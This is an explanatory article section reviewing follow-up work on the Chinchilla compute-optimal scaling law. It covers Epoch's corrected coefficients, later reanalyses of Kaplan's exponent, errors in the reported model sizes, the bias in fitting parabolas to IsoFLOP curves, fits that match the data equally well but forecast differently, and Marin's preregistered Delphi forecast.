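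The blogger nostalgebraist used the original coefficients in *chinchilla's wild implications*, the post that warned of a shortage of text. Epoch's correction weakens the case that data is the bottleneck but doesn't overturn it. Under Epoch's law, limited data adds 0.13 nats to Gopher's loss instead of 0.25, which is still more than twice what the model's limited size adds.

Two of Epoch's studies had relied on the old values, and David Owen, also at Epoch, had cited those values in work on predicting benchmark scores. Besiroglu and colleagues listed all three among the affected work when they announced the replication, but the announcement did not include corrected results for any of them.

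## Later tests of the corrected law and of fitting practice

Epoch's refit supported growing model size and training data at about the same rate and training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The original Approach 3 had put both rules in doubt. But Epoch had only the data it could read off a figure of DeepMind's runs. A stronger test required new models, which other researchers soon trained while investigating why Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that model size should grow much faster than data.

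### New runs and the 2020 exponent

In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs of their own. Their models had 5 million to 901 million parameters and trained on two public collections of web text. The team first copied Kaplan's methods as closely as they could, then corrected one thing at a time. On RefinedWeb, the larger collection, the exponent a fell at every step:

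| Setup | Exponent a | Best model size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's methods | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Final layer counted | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tuned optimiser settings, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

(The starting value is close to Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. The more familiar 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each training step.)

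Kaplan's team left the final layer out of their compute estimates. This layer turns a model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token, and omitting it makes little difference for a large model but misses about 90 percent of the compute for the smallest ones. Kaplan's warmup, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. Some of the small models should have finished training before then, so they needed extra data to get through the warmup. This made the best amount of data appear to grow slowly with compute and the best model size appear to grow quickly.

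DeepMind had blamed learning-rate decay for the disagreement over how to divide compute between model size and data. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.497 with no decay. Decay lowers the loss, but it explains little of the disagreement.

At Chinchilla's compute budget, a model with 77 billion parameters would train on about 1.27 trillion tokens, or 16.5 per parameter. The team's 95 percent interval for the model size, 70 to 86 billion parameters, corresponds to 13 to 20 tokens per parameter, which includes Epoch's 18. This is the best outside support for Epoch's fit, because the models, text and code were all new. The main weakness is that the team extrapolated from compute budgets of at most about 2.6×10^19 FLOPs to Chinchilla's, which is 23,000 times larger.

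In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion, mostly by simulation. They focused on the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token inside the model, which Kaplan's team left out of their parameter counts. Pearce and Song used a loss law from the Chinchilla study to simulate 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting embeddings, which is about the range Kaplan used. When they applied Approach 1 to the simulated training curves, they got an exponent close to 0.73, even though the law they started from implies roughly equal scaling.

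A rough calculation shows how this can happen. By their estimate, a model with n non-embedding parameters has n + 47,491·n^(1/3) parameters in total. In the smallest models, embeddings make up over 99 percent of the total, so it grows roughly as n^(1/3). Under equal scaling, D grows at the same rate. Kaplan's measure of compute, C = 6nD, then grows as n^(4/3), so n grows as C^(3/4), an exponent of 0.75 instead of the 0.5 obtained by counting all parameters. In models with billions of parameters, the embeddings hardly matter, and the exponent returns to 0.5.

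Pearce and Song also trained models, but only very small ones, with up to 5 million parameters. According to Porian and colleagues, Pearce and Song's analysis used the data Epoch extracted. The analysis explains Kaplan's result well but adds little independent evidence that the true exponent is 0.5.

Other estimates for text vary more than the term "equal scaling" implies. Czech and colleagues' compilation of published exponents includes values of a from 0.450 to 0.578 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone, depending on the dataset. With every thousandfold increase in compute, the best number of tokens per parameter doubles if a is 0.450 and falls by about two-thirds if a is 0.578. DeepSeek attributed its highest value, from the OpenWebText2 dataset, to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of it.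 They also mention a study by Hu and colleagues that used Approach 3 and found a higher optimal number of tokens per parameter than DeepMind's law gives. Twenty tokens per parameter is a reasonable starting point for ordinary web text, but the optimum could differ for other data.

### Errors in the model sizes

The law also depends on model size, N, and DeepMind's reported sizes turned out to be ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues recalculated the sizes of the 50 models listed in the Chinchilla paper from their published dimensions. They used a standard formula, which adds up the parameters in the embeddings, four matrices per layer for attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to each other) and two for the rest of the layer. All 50 results differed from the printed sizes, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent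 at most. With five attention matrices per layer instead of four, the formula matched 44 of the 50. DeepMind's models may have had a fifth matrix, since some methods of encoding word order need one.

The team refitted the law with each of the three sets of sizes. None of the five coefficients changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. In all three fits, the ratio declined slightly with compute, by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase, but the uncertainty was too large to tell these slopes apart.

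Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes to see which errors would undermine the result. Multiplying every N by a constant c changes only the fitted A, not the exponents, because A/N^α equals A·c^α/(cN)^α. Overcounting every model's parameters by 10 percent would lower the apparent best ratio of tokens to parameters by about 9 percent at all budgets.

Adding a constant is more damaging because it changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones, which distorts the relationship between size and loss. The team added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, when the smallest model had 42 million, and α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters, D/N, varies as compute, C, to the power (α − β)/(α + β). With β at about 0.37, each tenfold increase in compute would halve this ratio at the lowest α and raise it by more than a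 third at the highest. Errors that grow or shrink steadily with model size have a similar effect. Omitting the embeddings is an error of this kind, which is why it misled Kaplan's team so badly.

Schaeffer and colleagues present their results as grounds for renewed confidence in Chinchilla. However, they ran their fits with Epoch's code and relied on reconstructed losses, because DeepMind has never released the originals. Their study therefore shows that Epoch's answer changes little despite sizeable errors in N, but it does not independently measure the ratio and could not have revealed a problem with the reconstructed losses or the formula.

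### The bias in Approach 2

Epoch's law also appeared to be supported by its agreement with Approaches 1 and 2. In March 2026, Czech and colleagues showed that Approach 2 can give the wrong answer even on noise-free data. They generated losses from a known law, fitted a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve, and found that its minimum was in the wrong place whenever α and β differed.

The reason is that an IsoFLOP curve is lopsided. Let x be ln(N/N_opt), the distance from the best model size on a logarithmic scale. With compute fixed, the parametric law becomes

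L(x) = E + P·e^(−αx) + Q·e^(βx)

where P and Q are the size term and the data term at the optimum. The slope is zero there, so αP = βQ. Near the optimum, the curve is approximately

L(x) ≈ L(0) + (K/2)·x² + (K/6)(β − α)·x³, where K = αP(α + β)

A parabola can match the loss curve's squared term but not its cubed term, which makes one side of the curve steeper than the other. If α is larger than β, the loss rises faster for models that are too small, which shifts the fitted parabola's minimum towards larger models. When α equals β, the cubed term vanishes and the minimum is correct.

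For 15 model sizes spaced evenly from −w to w on a natural-log scale centered on the optimum, fitting a least-squares parabola shifts the estimated minimum by about 0.114·(α − β)·w². If the sizes run from a sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times it, w is 2.77. With DeepMind's printed exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the shift is 0.052, so the chosen model is about 5 percent too big. This matches the simulations, in which Approach 2 recommended 5.1 percent too few tokens. The shift does not depend on the compute budget, so Approach 2 gets the exponent right but the absolute size wrong by the same percentage at every budget.

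Errors also arise when the grid of model sizes isn't centred on the best size, which researchers have to guess before they run the experiment. If their guess is off by the same factor at every compute budget, the exponent is still correct, but if the error grows with compute, the exponent is wrong too. Czech and colleagues saw signs of off-centre grids in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models.

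They estimated the cost for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8×10^25 FLOPs to train. They extracted the data points from Meta's figure with Epoch's technique and fitted both approaches to them. Approach 2 recommended about 60 percent more tokens than Approach 3. If Approach 3 is right, a developer who followed Approach 2 could have reached the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute, worth about $1.4 million (90 percent interval, $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

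Most of that 6.5 percent came from the particular runs Meta had to fit, not from unequal exponents. Llama 3's exponents are nearly equal, and a simulation with the same law, narrow grids and a deliberate drift in their centres lost only 0.2 percent. Nearly all of the 6.5 percent disappeared when the team removed off-centre points and budgets whose curves were almost flat.

The lopsidedness matters little to Epoch's argument. Even on the widest grid, the model size Approach 2 recommends would be only about 1.6 percent too small with Epoch's exponents and about 5 percent too big with DeepMind's. The published recommendations for Gopher's budget were much further apart, at 63 billion parameters from Approach 2 and 40 billion from Approach 3. Fitting a parabola can't account for a gap that large, so early stopping is still the better explanation.

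The agreement between Epoch's law and Approach 2 now looks less secure. Epoch compared its law with the exponents that DeepMind had published for Approach 2. When Czech and colleagues fitted both Approach 2 and Approach 3 to the reconstructed Chinchilla data and extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, the two disagreed. Judged by their Approach 3 fit, following Approach 2's recommendation would waste 37.9 percent of the compute, or 12.5 percent after they filtered the data. Under a law shaped like Epoch's, that much waste would mean getting the model size wrong by a factor of about 3.2, or about 1.9 with the filtered data.

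As a software check in the same paper, the team fitted the parametric law to 217 Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOPs, using squared errors in the logarithm of the loss instead of the Huber penalty. Their exponent a was 0.557, compared with Epoch's 0.513. At Chinchilla's budget, their coefficients imply a compute-optimal model with about 114 billion parameters and only 8 tokens per parameter. This fit leaves out the largest runs and gives outliers more weight, so it is probably a worse guide than Epoch's. But the two values of a differ by about 2.5 of Epoch's standard errors, which suggests that the choice of runs and penalty adds uncertainty that the bootstrap does not capture.

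Agreement with Approach 2 therefore supports Epoch's law less strongly than it first appeared to. Approach 1 doesn't use parabolas, and neither did Porian and colleagues, who interpolated between the points on each curve. Their results still favour Epoch's law. Epoch's case against the original coefficients is that they fitted the runs badly, which doesn't depend on Approach 2.

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole law (Approach 3) instead of using parabolas (Approach 2). Even with equal exponents and perfectly centred grids, Approach 2's estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of Approach 3's. They also offer a version of Approach 3 that is easier to optimise. Once α and β are fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives the best values of those three directly, leaving only two numbers to search for instead of five. In one test,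 the curvature in the steepest direction was about 350 billion times that in the flattest for the five-number search, compared with about 11 times for the two-number search. When the ratio is so large, an optimiser can easily meet its stopping criteria before making progress in the flat directions, which are mainly those of A and B.

The shortcut requires squared errors in the loss itself, so it does not work with DeepMind's Huber penalty on log losses. Mlodozeniec and Frei report informally that fits that penalize errors in log loss extrapolate better.

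### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even with a perfect optimiser, the data might not determine the law precisely. In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei examined this using four sets of runs: 123 from Chinchilla that Epoch had digitised, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from Apple and 81 from the open project Delphi. They found the minimum fitting penalty and showed that the standard procedure had left the penalty 2 to 180 percent above it.

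They used branch and bound to search a large box of possible coefficients, after rewriting the law so that raising any coefficient can only raise the predicted losses. The lowest and highest corners of a box then give the lowest and highest losses that its coefficients can predict for each run. If a run's actual loss falls outside that range, every law in the box has an error of at least the loss's distance from the range. Adding up the penalties for these minimum errors gives a lower bound on the total penalty for any law in the box. The algorithm discards any box whose lower bound is above the penalty of the best fit so far, splits the others and repeats. When it stops, no law in the original box can fit better than its answer by more than a chosen margin. An ordinary optimiser doesn't guarantee this, and on the Llama 3 data a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from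 3,125.

Mlodozeniec and Frei then looked for other laws that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit, and compared their forecasts at up to 300 times the largest training budget. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these laws by a factor of 14 on one dataset and 146 on another, with the other two datasets in between. Laws that differ by a few percent in predicted loss can differ this much in compute. Under Epoch's law, for example, giving Chinchilla 14 times as much compute would lower its loss by only about 0.06 nats.

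These factors reflect both the optimiser missing the best fit and different laws fitting the data almost equally well. Some of the alternative laws fitted better than the standard answer, so part of the spread comes from the optimiser having missed the minimum. The two researchers could not separate these problems on real data, because finding a guaranteed range for a five-coefficient law at such small tolerances needed more compute than they had. They did separate them for a simpler law on an artificial dataset, where two fits within 1 percent of the minimum differed 75-fold in compute. But they had designed that dataset, with ten points and a bend in the middle, so that several laws would fit it. The result therefore proves that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

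Early stopping probably caused some of the 2 to 180 percent excess, because Mlodozeniec and Frei's baseline averages the penalties, as the 2022 fit did, and keeps SciPy's default settings. On all four datasets the standard fits were within 10^−5 of the minimum, and SciPy's default limit on the slope is loose enough to leave a gap of that size. Mlodozeniec and Frei do not make this connection and instead emphasise the many local minima and the coarse grid of starting points. Repeating the fits with much tighter tolerances would show how much each contributed.

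### Reporting and held-out runs

Readers often can't check for such problems because papers leave out the details. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed more than 50 scaling-law papers in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) and proposed a checklist for authors. According to a summary of the survey by Czech and colleagues, more than half of the papers did not fully specify the optimiser, the penalty or the starting points. Better reporting would help, but the Chinchilla paper described all three. The error was in finer details, namely the averaging and the stopping tests. Someone with the code and the losses could have found it in an afternoon.

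Delphi, released in 2026 by an open research group called Marin, is a set of models trained on budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. Marin published the checkpoints, the code and the data behind its plots. It fitted its scaling law only to the smaller runs, held out runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, and registered a forecast for the largest run in advance. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss, although the runs it was based on had used 300 times less compute. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, according to Marin's *About Delphi*, or about 25 tokens per parameter.

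The forecast was a demanding test because the group could not adjust its law after seeing the result. It also helps in interpreting the 14- to 146-fold range, since Delphi is one of the four datasets in that analysis and its largest run lies at about the distance where Mlodozeniec and Frei compared the most extreme laws. The ends of their range come from the most extreme laws that a local search could find, so the full range may be wider. The range also does not measure how likely each law is.

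An accurate forecast of the loss is weak evidence about the best ratio of tokens to parameters, though. Under Epoch's law, using the original coefficients at Chinchilla's compute budget raises the loss by about 0.003 nats, or 0.15 percent. That is smaller than Delphi's margin of 0.2 percent, so a law could pass this test and still give a ratio three times too high. To test the ratio itself, a developer would have to train several models of different sizes at the largest budget.
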